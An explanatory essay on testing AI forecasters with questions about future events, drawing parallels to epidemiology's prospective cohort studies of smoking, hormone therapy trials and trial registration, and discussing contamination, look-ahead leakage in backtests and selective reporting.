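# Testing AI on Future Events: Lessons from Epidemiology's Prospective Studies

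## Training contamination, questions about the future, and prospective studies

Researchers judge AI models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark result is meaningful only if the answers were not in the model's training data. This is hard to ensure for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on a vast amount of text from the public web. One way to avoid this problem is to ask about events that have not happened yet, record the model's forecasts, and score them once the outcomes are known. Epidemiologists, who study the patterns and causes of disease in populations, adopted a similar approach in the 1950s. Until then, the evidence on smoking and lung cancer had come mostly from the histories of people who were already ill. The new studies recorded people's smoking habits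 first and then tracked deaths among them.

### Contamination and the training cutoff

Training contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or of text that reveals them, in the data a model learned from. It can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers publish a benchmark so that others can use it. Users then copy it into code repositories, argue about the harder items on forums and print worked solutions in papers, and the next large collection of web text includes this material. A model trained on it may give a correct answer that it absorbed in training, which looks the same as one it worked out. A high score on a fixed public test therefore means less as the test's answers spread.

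The obvious defence against contamination is to ask about events after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data is said to contain nothing. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. The answer became final on January 1, 2024, so the question is a fair test for a model with a cutoff before the end of 2023, but a model with a cutoff in the middle of 2024 may have seen the answer in training. Whole question sets become outdated in the same way. Danny Halawi and colleagues built one from events that were resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and before the end of 2024 the newest models had cutoffs after that period.

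A model's training data may also include information from after its stated cutoff. Karger and colleagues point out that people usually estimate the cutoff from the dates of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that later stages may add newer information. They also note that developers have a financial interest in their models' scores, and that the subtler ways of tuning a model to a known test are hard to detect.

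Their own benchmark avoids the problem by using only future-resolving questions, whose answers do not exist anywhere when the forecast is recorded. No training set can contain the answers, however recent it is and whatever its developer says about it. It can contain evidence about what is likely to happen, but the benchmark is meant to test how well a system uses that evidence. Originally, an automated system drew 1,000 questions every two weeks from prediction markets (where people bet on events), forecasting sites and public data series.

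### Forecasting questions and the Brier score

A forecasting question asks for the probability that a stated event will happen by a stated date. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. The question, with a question date of December 12, 2023, is whether the rocket company SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. Its resolution, the forecasters' term for the recorded decision on how a question came out, was yes and became final on March 14, 2024.

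This is a future-resolving question if a tester puts it to a model on the question date. A tester could also ask it today and instruct the model to answer as if it were still December 2023. That would be a backtest, in which a model forecasts, as of a past date, an outcome the tester already knows. Backtests are popular because they produce hundreds of scores in an afternoon, while future-resolving questions may take months or years.

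The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a model gave the SpaceX flight a probability of 0.8, its score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Had there been no such flight, the same forecast would have scored 0.64. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, whatever the outcome, so 0.25 is the baseline for forecasts that offer no information.

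The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event to be *p* but announces *f*. The score this forecaster should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by announcing a probability other than the one they believe. The second term comes from the event's own uncertainty and does not depend on the announcement. A forecaster who knew that an event had a probability of exactly 0.8 should still expect a score of 0.16, and would get 0.64 one time in five. One question therefore reveals very little about a forecaster, and even an average over many questions depends a good deal on luck.

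Real differences between forecasters can be small by comparison. Lee and colleagues report that in *ForecastBench*'s first round, in the summer of 2024, the pooled forecasts of superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.096 and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122.

### Two studies of smoking

In England and Wales, deaths attributed to lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, investigated why. Neither set out to implicate tobacco. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Doll (2000) recalled that both men smoked at the time and that he suspected car exhaust or the tar on new roads.

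They used what epidemiologists now call a case-control study. The investigator finds people who have the disease (the cases) and similar people who do not (the controls), then checks whether the cases had been exposed to the suspected cause more often. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*, describe the design as anchored on the date of the outcome. This makes it a retrospective study, one that begins when the outcomes are known and reconstructs what came before.

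Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported on 709 lung-cancer patients from 20 London hospitals. For each patient, interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex and about the same age, nearly always in the same hospital. Two of the 649 men with lung cancer (0.3%) had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in the control group (4.2%). Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had been smoking the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

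The evidence depended on what sick people told interviewers about their past. The interviewers were not supposed to know which cancer each patient was thought to have, but they did in all but 61 of 1,732 interviews. In 209 cases, they believed the patient had lung cancer and the diagnosis later proved wrong, which made it possible to check for bias. If the interviewers had recorded heavier smoking whenever they expected lung cancer, these patients should have looked like the true cases. Instead, their recorded habits matched those of patients without lung cancer.

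This strong check persuaded few people. According to Doll (2001), in *Cohort studies*, most scientists of the time were not used to the idea that a case-control study could support a firm conclusion about causes. Leroy Burney, the US Surgeon General, later wrote in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959) that critics considered the retrospective method "subject to unavoidable bias". They worried partly about recall bias, the tendency of people who know they are ill to remember their past differently. They also worried about the comparison group, which Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, treated as a serious objection to the whole method.

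Hill's answer was to start with people who were still healthy. If smoking caused lung cancer, the smokers among them should later die of it more often than the non-smokers, and heavy smokers more often than light ones. Testing that prediction required a cohort study, in which investigators record people's characteristics and then follow them to see what happens. Hill proposed studying doctors, who might take an interest, could describe their habits accurately and would be easy to trace through the Medical Register. At the end of October 1951, he and Doll sent a one-page questionnaire to about 60,000 doctors, and some 40,000 replied.

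Doll and Hill (1954), in *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits*, described the new study as "prospective", perhaps the first use of the word in this sense. A prospective study records exposures or predictions before the outcomes occur. Doll and Hill recorded the doctors' smoking histories before any diagnosis, so nobody could adjust a history to fit one. The non-smokers came from the same group of doctors as the smokers, so the study did not need controls from a hospital ward.

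The first results took two and a half years. By then, as Doll recalled, enough doctors had died of lung cancer to show that the deaths fell mainly among the cigarette smokers, and particularly among the heaviest. After four and a half years there had been 84 deaths from the disease among the men aged 35 and over, and Burney gives the death rates, adjusted for age:

| Smoking habit at the start | Lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 |
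|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 |
| Light smokers | 47 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 |
| Heavy smokers | 166 |

The 40,000 questionnaires yielded data on only 84 deaths. Most people do not get the disease in any given year, so a prospective study needs many participants and long follow-up. The doctors' study had both. *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease* draws on 34,439 of the male doctors and follows their deaths to November 2016.

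A second cohort study, by E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn for the American Cancer Society, is in one way even better evidence, because its purpose, Hammond told Doll, was to disprove the link between smoking and lung cancer. Among its 187,783 men, those who had smoked only cigarettes died of lung cancer at ten times the rate of those who had never smoked.

None of this showed that the retrospective studies had been wrong. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts the evidence that the Surgeon General's committee reviewed in 1964. Twenty-five case-control studies gave a summary odds ratio of 5.43 (for a rare disease, roughly how many times the risk is multiplied), and seven cohort studies gave a mortality ratio of 10.8. The case-control studies had the direction right and, if anything, understated the effect. Doll later saw one reason for this in the 1950 study, whose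 control group included patients with heart attacks and chronic bronchitis. Smoking also causes these conditions, so the controls smoked more than healthy people would have. Critics had worried about errors that would exaggerate the link, but this one made it look weaker. This is a reason for caution about retrospective results in general, including AI backtests, because we can know that a method is open to bias without knowing the direction of the bias.

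### How the two fields correspond

The comparison between AI testing and epidemiology works part by part.

| Test of an AI forecaster | Epidemiological study |
|---|---|
| Question | Participant |
| Forecast | Baseline measurement, such as the smoking questionnaire |
| Resolution | Outcome, such as death from lung cancer |
| Test on future-resolving questions | Prospective cohort study |
| Backtest | Retrospective study |

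The last row needs a qualification, because not all retrospective studies are case-control studies. In what Doll calls the retrospective cohort study, the investigator takes old records, for instance of who received radiotherapy or who entered a certain trade, and follows those people up to the present. The study starts late, but the records date from before the outcome. A backtest that gives the model only news articles saved before the question date is much like this, except that the model makes its forecast after the event and may have learned the outcome in training. In that respect the model is more like the hospital patient answering questions about the past than an old employment record.

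Questions about the future, like cohort studies, need carefully chosen start dates. A poorly chosen start date in a cohort study can create immortal time, a period of follow-up in which the outcome cannot occur under the study's own definitions.

The analogy between the two kinds of study is weakest in their purpose. A benchmark usually measures how accurate forecasts were, while most of the epidemiology cited here estimates the effect of an exposure. Doll and Hill wanted to know whether smoking kills, and made no forecast for any individual doctor. Causation is harder to establish than accuracy, and recording people's smoking before the outcomes was not enough on its own. Burney reports that the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested genes might influence both whether people smoke and whether they get cancer. Fisher's argument applies as much to prospective studies as to retrospective ones.

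Fisher's objection does not apply to a plain accuracy score. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores 0.04, however the model arrived at 0.8. But testers often also want to know whether access to a search engine or a new training method improves a model's forecasts, which is a question about the effect of an exposure. A tester who compares models that have search with models that lack it must then worry, as Fisher did about smokers, that the two groups differ in some other way.

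## What forecasting before the outcome protects against

Questions about future events guard against contamination only if the forecasts are made before the answers are known, which depends on how the organisers run the test. ForecastBench is a useful example because the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, publishes the timetable, questions and forecasts.

### One round of ForecastBench

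Each round draws on a bank of questions that an automated system updates every night, adding new questions, recording the latest figures for existing ones, and removing those that have resolved or are badly worded. In 2024, Karger and colleagues counted 6,435 questions in the bank. About a third were market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The rest were dataset questions, which the system writes by filling in templates with figures from public sources such as ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest.

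A round now has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from the round of September 28, 2025. One dataset question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley world record a month later, and one market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

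Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out the timetable for outside teams. For the round of November 9, 2025, it works out as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 30 | The system draws the 500 questions from the bank |
| November 9, 0:00 UTC | The organisers release the questions to the teams |
| November 9, 23:59:59 UTC | Forecasts are due |
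| November 10 | The organisers publish the forecasts |
| November 23 | The first resolutions and scores appear |
| December 29 | New models join the leaderboard |

The organisers have ten days between the draw and the deadline to survey human forecasters on some of the same questions. Because of this gap, the background figures supplied with a question, such as the current inflation rate, are usually about ten days old by the deadline. Teams entering a model get only 24 hours. Karger and colleagues wanted to leave them little time to game the test, and they made the original set of 1,000 questions too large for anyone to realistically answer by hand.

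A team could improve its average by skipping the hard questions, so the organisers fill in any missing forecasts. Under the 2024 rules, they entered 0.5 for a dataset question and the crowd's forecast on the due date for a market question. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that a model now needs forecasts for 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard.

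Once the forecasts are in, the system checks every night for new outcomes. In the original design, each dataset question required eight forecasts, at horizons from seven days to ten years, so a single question can produce scores for a decade. A market question has a provisional score until the platform settles it, and then gets a final one. New models join the leaderboard after 50 days because the organisers found they needed about that long to estimate a model's performance reliably. GPT-5, for example, made its first forecasts on August 31, 2025 and was due to appear on October 20.

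Other live tests also collect forecasts before outcomes are known, but with different questions and timetables. FutureX collects questions from 195 websites and takes submissions every Wednesday. Its questions have four difficulty levels, from multiple choice to open-ended questions about volatile quantities, and the hardest level makes up 40% of the overall score. Prophet Arena takes unresolved events from prediction markets, gives models background material on each, and measures the accuracy of their probabilities and the return they would have earned by betting according to those probabilities.

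Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a test called FutureEval in which its staff ask all the major models most of the site's open questions, using one fixed prompt. Metaculus also holds tournaments for forecasting bots built by outside developers. FutureEval includes numeric questions, which bots answer with a probability distribution, while ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. The model rankings count only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast, because performance tends to worsen as the training data ages.

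### Why the order matters, and what it requires

Forecasting before the outcome keeps the answer out of both the training data and what the model reads while forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcomes that reach a model through its training data from those that reach it through its inputs, as when a search returns an article written after the forecast date, which is a form of look-ahead leakage. In a live test, no article reporting the outcome exists yet, so the tester can let the model search the whole web. Backtests usually have to restrict the model to saved pages or a simulated news feed, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

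Both protections work only if the answer is still undecided when the AI makes its forecast. Suppose a tester asks about last month's inflation rate the day before the statistics office publishes it. The figure is already in the office's files, and someone may have leaked it. The question is probably safe in practice, but that depends on the figure staying secret, not on the forecast coming before the outcome.

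Metaculus describes forecasting as "guaranteed leak-proof". That guarantee holds only if organisers store each forecast, with the time it arrived, where the team cannot change it. ForecastBench publishes forecasts a day after the deadline, so anyone can download a copy and compare it with what the organisers later score. A tester who wants to keep forecasts private can instead publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone altered a single digit in the file, the hash would no longer match.

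Nobody should add forecasts to a round after its deadline, a practice known as backfilling. Backfilling would give a new model an instant track record, but Bastani and colleagues rule it out, which makes some comparisons harder. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters who took part in July 2024, so the organisers can compare them only indirectly, through other models whose questions overlap with both.

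The system behind the forecasts should also stay the same, or any changes should be disclosed. A developer can update a model without changing its name, and a team can rewrite its prompts halfway through a season. A single leaderboard entry would then mix the results of two systems. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) tested agents that keep learning by letting them learn from the previous week's resolved FutureX questions, then freezing them for the week being scored. Forecasters can still revise a forecast as news comes in, provided the earlier version stays on record with its own date.

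Finally, testers should report every run. Suppose a team enters five equally good versions of its system and advertises only the one that did best. In ForecastBench's first round, the leading model scored 0.122, with a confidence interval from 0.099 to 0.146, according to Karger and colleagues. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 0.012. The best of five independent results would then be expected to beat their average by 1.16 standard errors, or about 0.014, through luck. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same questions, so the gain would be smaller. But small gains matter, since only 0.020 separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters on the 2025 leaderboard.

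Contest rules can limit this kind of selection. In Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026), each user could enter only one bot for prizes, and the bots had to post their reasoning with each forecast, without human involvement.

### The experience of trial registration

Medical researchers had a similar problem with selective reporting. A clinical trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and artery width. If the investigators choose their main outcome after seeing the data, they have several chances to find a benefit. To prevent this, investigators register the trial publicly before the results are known and name its primary outcome, the one by which others should judge the treatment. The main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew out of a law passed in 1997.

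Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trial results from before and after 2000, around the time registration began. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

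Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if the investigators had been free to make one of those measures the primary outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked much like the earlier ones.

This is suggestive evidence for registration, but the comparison is observational, since trials were not randomly assigned to be registered or unregistered. All of the later trials had been registered before publication and none of the earlier ones had, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could discount some alternative explanations. For instance, the share of trials using a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%. They could not rule out others, such as better routine care, which leaves a new treatment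 less room to show a benefit, or closer involvement by the institute in designing the trials. They say that their data cannot show causation.

Studies in other fields have not found the same pattern. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. It suggests that sponsors may have registered early the trials they expected to go well. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies had no lower share of positive results, although they did have larger samples. The case for registration therefore rests more on its logic than on a measured effect. Readers who can see the original plan can tell whether the researchers followed it.

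The same logic applies to AI forecasting, though the choices to guard against are different. In a trial, the danger is choosing among outcomes. A forecasting round fixes its questions in advance, but even after the forecasts are locked, researchers can still choose which model version, rounds, subset of questions and scoring rule to report. ForecastBench changed its scoring rule in 2025, from the plain Brier score to one that adjusts for question difficulty. The organisers had a good reason, since models from different rounds had answered different questions. Because the forecasts are public, anyone who doubts the change can work out the scores under the old rule.

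### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's collection, only the Women's Health Initiative trial of estrogen plus progestin found significant harm on its primary outcome. That trial is also the best-known evidence of how much a prospective design can miss.

Doctors prescribe hormone therapy to relieve the symptoms of menopause. During the 1980s and 1990s, observational studies reported that women who took it had less coronary heart disease. Prentice, Langer and colleagues, in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, put the apparent reduction at 40–50%. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, cites a 1998 analysis that pooled many such studies, not all of them prospective, and found a reduction of about a third. One of the prospective studies was the Nurses' Health Study, whose investigators asked nurses about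 their hormone use and followed them to see who fell ill.

The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo. In 2002, after about five years of follow-up, its investigators reported that the rate of coronary heart disease was 29% higher among the women on hormones (a hazard ratio of 1.29).

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed data from the Nurses' Health Study as if they came from a sequence of small trials. At the start of each trial, they took the women who would have been eligible and compared those who then began combined therapy with those who did not. As in the standard analysis of a real trial, women stayed in their original group even if they later stopped or started treatment.

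| Evidence on combined therapy | Ratio for coronary heart disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Pooled observational studies, 1998 | 0.66 (0.53–0.84) |
| Women's Health Initiative trial, 2002 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Nurses' Health Study reanalysis, first two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Reanalysis, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Reanalysis, women within ten years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) |
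| Reanalysis, other women | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) |

The reanalysis no longer showed a large protective effect. Its estimates suggested harm in the first two years, as the trial's had, and almost no difference over the whole follow-up. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement between the nurses' data and the trial. All four confidence intervals are wide and include 1, so the reanalysis is better evidence that the two studies are compatible than of any exact effect.

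The earlier studies went wrong partly because of whom they compared. *Point*, an essay on studies of this kind, explains that the studies began with women who were already taking hormones. Most of these women had passed the early period in which the treatment raises the risk, and women who had a heart attack soon after starting treatment were less likely to be in the group. Suissa also finds immortal time in several of the hormone studies, including one that counted women as users because of prescriptions they began years after follow-up started.

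The prospective record ruled out recall bias but did not prevent any of this. Hernán and colleagues used data from the same study but changed the comparison and the starting point. Recording data before the outcome keeps the outcome from influencing the record, but an investigator can still draw the wrong conclusion from that record.

For AI tests, the warning applies most directly to claims about why one system forecasts better than another. Testers have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because they can run the same model twice on the same questions and change one thing. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6 on 126 live Polymarket questions with and without a tool that lets the model condense its notes and continue from the summary. With the tool, its Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.193. The tool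 is the obvious explanation, although with 126 questions the difference could also be due to chance.

The same paper also compares the team's fully trained system with GPT-5.5 on ForecastBench, where they scored 0.151 and 0.184 respectively. The comparison shows which system forecast better on those questions, but it is much weaker evidence of why, because the systems differ in their underlying model, training and tools.

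A good score on sealed forecasts also doesn't show that the reasoning behind them was sound. Chai and colleagues manually checked 150 forecasting runs on 30 live questions for errors such as overstating the evidence. Forecasts were correct about as often in runs with errors as in runs without them. Thirty questions are too few to settle the matter, but the result is consistent with the large part luck plays in Brier scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns more generally that, even when nothing has leaked, a model that does well on a benchmark may not forecast well elsewhere, for example because the benchmark's questions are unlike the ones people need answered.

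### Protection ends at resolution

Once a question resolves, its answer can enter training data, just as the answers to any other benchmark can. ForecastBench releases its questions, forecasts and resolutions as public datasets, and Karger and colleagues offer the forecasts for training future models.

A forecast that a team locked in before the outcome remains a fair test of the model that made it, however old the question becomes. Testing a model on the question for the first time after it resolves is a backtest. The questions in a set also expire at different times. The answer to whether McIntosh would still hold her record in late October 2025 became public within weeks, while the question about Mars could stay open until 2030.

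Researchers save time by reusing questions whose outcomes are already known. *Agentic Time Machine* describes slow feedback as the main constraint of live tests, and lists projects that turn resolved questions into offline tests with evidence collected in advance.

*ForeDreamer* (2026) is a recent example. It tested a forecasting system that stores and refines its own methods, using a snapshot of 1,200 resolved Prophet Arena questions dated June to November 2025 and 208 FutureX questions that ended between January and March 2026. Both sets came from live benchmarks, where the answers could not leak because the events had not yet happened. In reusing the questions, *ForeDreamer* limited searches to material published before each question's cutoff date. As a further check for leakage, it ran the system on GPT-5-Nano, whose training cutoff came before the questions. These precautions are sensible,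 but they depend on publication dates and stated cutoffs, which a live test does not have to rely on.

Reuse also makes it easier to pick a favourable result, because every outcome is already available. ForeDreamer kept the five versions of its system that did best on a small validation set, ran all five on the test questions, and reported the best test result. On FutureX, this was 41.1% correct with one of the models, against 35.0% for the best competing method. The test had about 188 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 3.6 percentage points. If the five versions were equally good and their errors independent, choosing the best would add about 4 points by luck. The five probably shared many errors, so the gain from luck should be smaller, but it may still explain part of the 6-point lead. A live test would have required entering all five before the deadline,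 and an outsider could have seen the other four.

### Abilities that are not predictions

Testing a model on future events requires an outcome to wait for, so it cannot directly test whether the model can prove a theorem, repair a program or translate a contract. Some of these tasks can be reworded as predictions. For example, a tester might ask whether a particular repair will pass a software project's checks next month. But a correct answer shows that the model can judge a repair, which is a different skill from writing one.

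For abilities of this kind, testers can instead use newly published tasks, such as problems from this year's mathematics contests or bugs users have just reported in a software project. A task published after a model's training cutoff should not be in its training data. The tester gets a score the same day and can test any skill whose tasks have checkable answers.

New contest problems and newly reported bugs offer weaker protection than future events because their answers may already exist. Whoever set a contest problem has a solution, and may have adapted the problem from one that has been online for years. The fix for a newly reported bug may already be in another copy of the code. Searching for earlier versions of a task can catch some of these cases, but a failed search does not prove that there are none. Solutions to a popular contest can also appear online within hours, and a model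 with web access could look them up.

| | Future-resolving question | Newly published task | Backtest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer exist when the model responds? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What guards against a memorised answer? | The order of events and a locked record | The training cutoff and the originality of the task | The training cutoff |
| Can the model safely search the web? | Yes | Only until solutions appear online | Only with later material removed |
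| How soon is there a score? | Days to years | The same day | The same day |
| What can it test? | Prediction | Any skill with a checkable answer | Prediction |

An earlier version of a task can affect the result even if it is not identical. A model that has seen a similar problem may recognise the method but still have to do the calculation, so its score would reflect both memory and skill.

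## How later information enters tests on past events

To backtest the SpaceX question from December 12, 2023 fairly, a tester needs a model that has learned nothing from text written after that date. The tester also needs news pages and data as they stood that day, and a question that someone could reasonably have asked then. If later information gets in through any of these, the test has look-ahead leakage.

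### What the model already knows

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example of a model that may have known about events after its stated training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met China's leader Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered November 15 in San Francisco. This may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

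A model's release date is a safer limit, because a developer cannot train it on text written after that date. But companies also give models hidden instructions, which they can update after release. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the news that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Another approach is to instruct the model to use only what was known on the forecast date. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how well this works. They split each model's written reasoning into separate claims and checked when each claim became public. They also estimated how much each claim moved the forecast by rerunning the model with different combinations of claims.

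On questions that resolved before the training cutoffs, claims from after the forecast date accounted for 5.2% of the total influence with Qwen3.5, 2.7% with Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% with Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that resolved after the cutoffs, whose outcomes could not have been in the training data, the figures were 0.6% or lower. The instruction therefore didn't fully prevent leakage, and the real amount may be larger, because an outcome learned in training can shift a model's probability without appearing in its written reasoning.

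*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well models predict share prices, weather, electricity demand and world events from past figures and news. On questions about the direction of share prices, models scored on average 147% higher (about two and a half times the score) on data from January 2023 to June 2024, before their training cutoffs, than on data from after the cutoffs. However, the paper's introduction gives 147% as the largest gain, not the average. Memory probably explains most of the gap, because share prices are so hard to predict, but some of it may be due to markets behaving differently in the two periods.

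### Searching the past with a present-day search engine

Testers often rely on a search engine's date filter to hide later pages from a model. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these filters on about 390 resolved questions from Metaculus. For each question, the researchers collected roughly 100 pages that the search engine dated to before the question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about what happened later.

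| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated or stated the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are imperfect. They matched human ratings on 76% of 134 pages, and most of the disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

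One question, opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose list of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023. In other cases the page's own date was wrong. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Readers can also infer the answer from an omission, as when a question asks whether the US and Iran will be at war by 2024 and a timeline of their conflict that runs to 2025 mentions no war.

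El Lahib and colleagues measured how much such pages help by giving them to the model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly indicated or stated the answer. This difference shows how much a leak helps when there is one. The average backtest would gain less, because the researchers chose only questions for which at least one page stated the answer.

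Search rankings can also leak later information, even when every page is old. *Pitfalls* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who saw those results in 2018 would have had a hint about what would matter later.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found much less leakage in their own forecasting system, estimating that about 1.65% of its search results contained later information. When they removed every response an automated checker had flagged, the Brier score barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. The small change is reassuring but not conclusive, because the checker missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample of 502 results. The system also did well on 64 live prediction markets in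 August 2025, where no later information existed, with a Brier score of 0.100.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Alur and colleagues report the share of search results that leak, while the most striking figures from El Lahib and colleagues are for the share of questions affected, which can be much larger. If 1.65% of results leak and a system reads 100 results for each question, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9835¹⁰⁰, or about 81%. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the true share of affected questions lower.

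Zhang and colleagues separated leakage through search from leakage through memory by using 827 ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. The models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Later claims accounted for less than 1% of the influence on the forecasts without search, compared with 17% to 19% with date-filtered search. Testing a model on events after its training cutoff therefore doesn't prevent leakage if the model searches the web after those events.

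### Questions written after the event

Some testers have a language model write large sets of questions from news articles. This leaks information because the news mostly covers things that happened. A newspaper may report that schools in Nevada have closed, but it is unlikely to report that schools in Washington have stayed open.

*Pitfalls* quotes a question from such a set about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October. A forecaster who knows how the set was made can guess that the answer is yes, even though the event was extremely unlikely beforehand.

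The researchers tested how far such clues go by training a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and testing it on later ones, without giving it any news. It reached about 80% accuracy. The paper's appendix describes these as four-option questions, for which guessing gives 25%, but its main text describes them as yes-or-no questions. The model had no information about the events, so it must have relied on patterns in the questions. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

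Some question writers add altered versions of their questions that resolve the other way. This helps to balance the answers, but the questions are still oddly specific, and it doesn't supply the questions that are missing. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a set drawn from the news is unlikely to include a question about its revenue later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could easily have faced that question and got it badly wrong.

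Questions that people wrote before the events avoid these problems. But a tester who keeps only the resolved questions may still reveal answers, because knowing that a question has resolved can be a clue to its answer.

### Recall bias and temporal bias in epidemiology

Recall bias, which critics suspected in the early studies of smoking, is the medical counterpart to a model's memory of the outcome. Researchers can measure it by comparing people's answers with records made at the time.

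*The Baby Hearts Study* checked the medicines that mothers remembered taking in early pregnancy against their medical records, both for mothers of babies with congenital heart disease and for a comparison group of other mothers. The memories of mothers of affected babies matched the records slightly less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was that, among women whose maternity records showed they had taken folic acid, mothers of affected babies were less likely to report it. They were looking back over a longer period, so ordinary forgetting may be the reason.

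Researchers may also blame recall bias for errors that have another cause. Case-control studies of diet and cancer tend to find stronger associations than cohort studies do, and recall bias is a common explanation. *Long Follow-Up Times Weaken Observational Diet–Cancer Study Outcomes* disputes this explanation because the strongest associations came from studies with the shortest follow-up. This finding suggests that the time between measurement and diagnosis also matters, though it doesn't rule out recall bias.

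*Temporal bias in case-control design* (Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines how the timing of measurements can make a disease look more predictable than it is. Case-control studies often measure people at or shortly before the onset of their disease, when they differ most from healthy people. A doctor trying to predict the disease sees patients at all stages and doesn't know who is about to fall ill. This exaggeration, called temporal bias, can occur even when every measurement is accurate and the study doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

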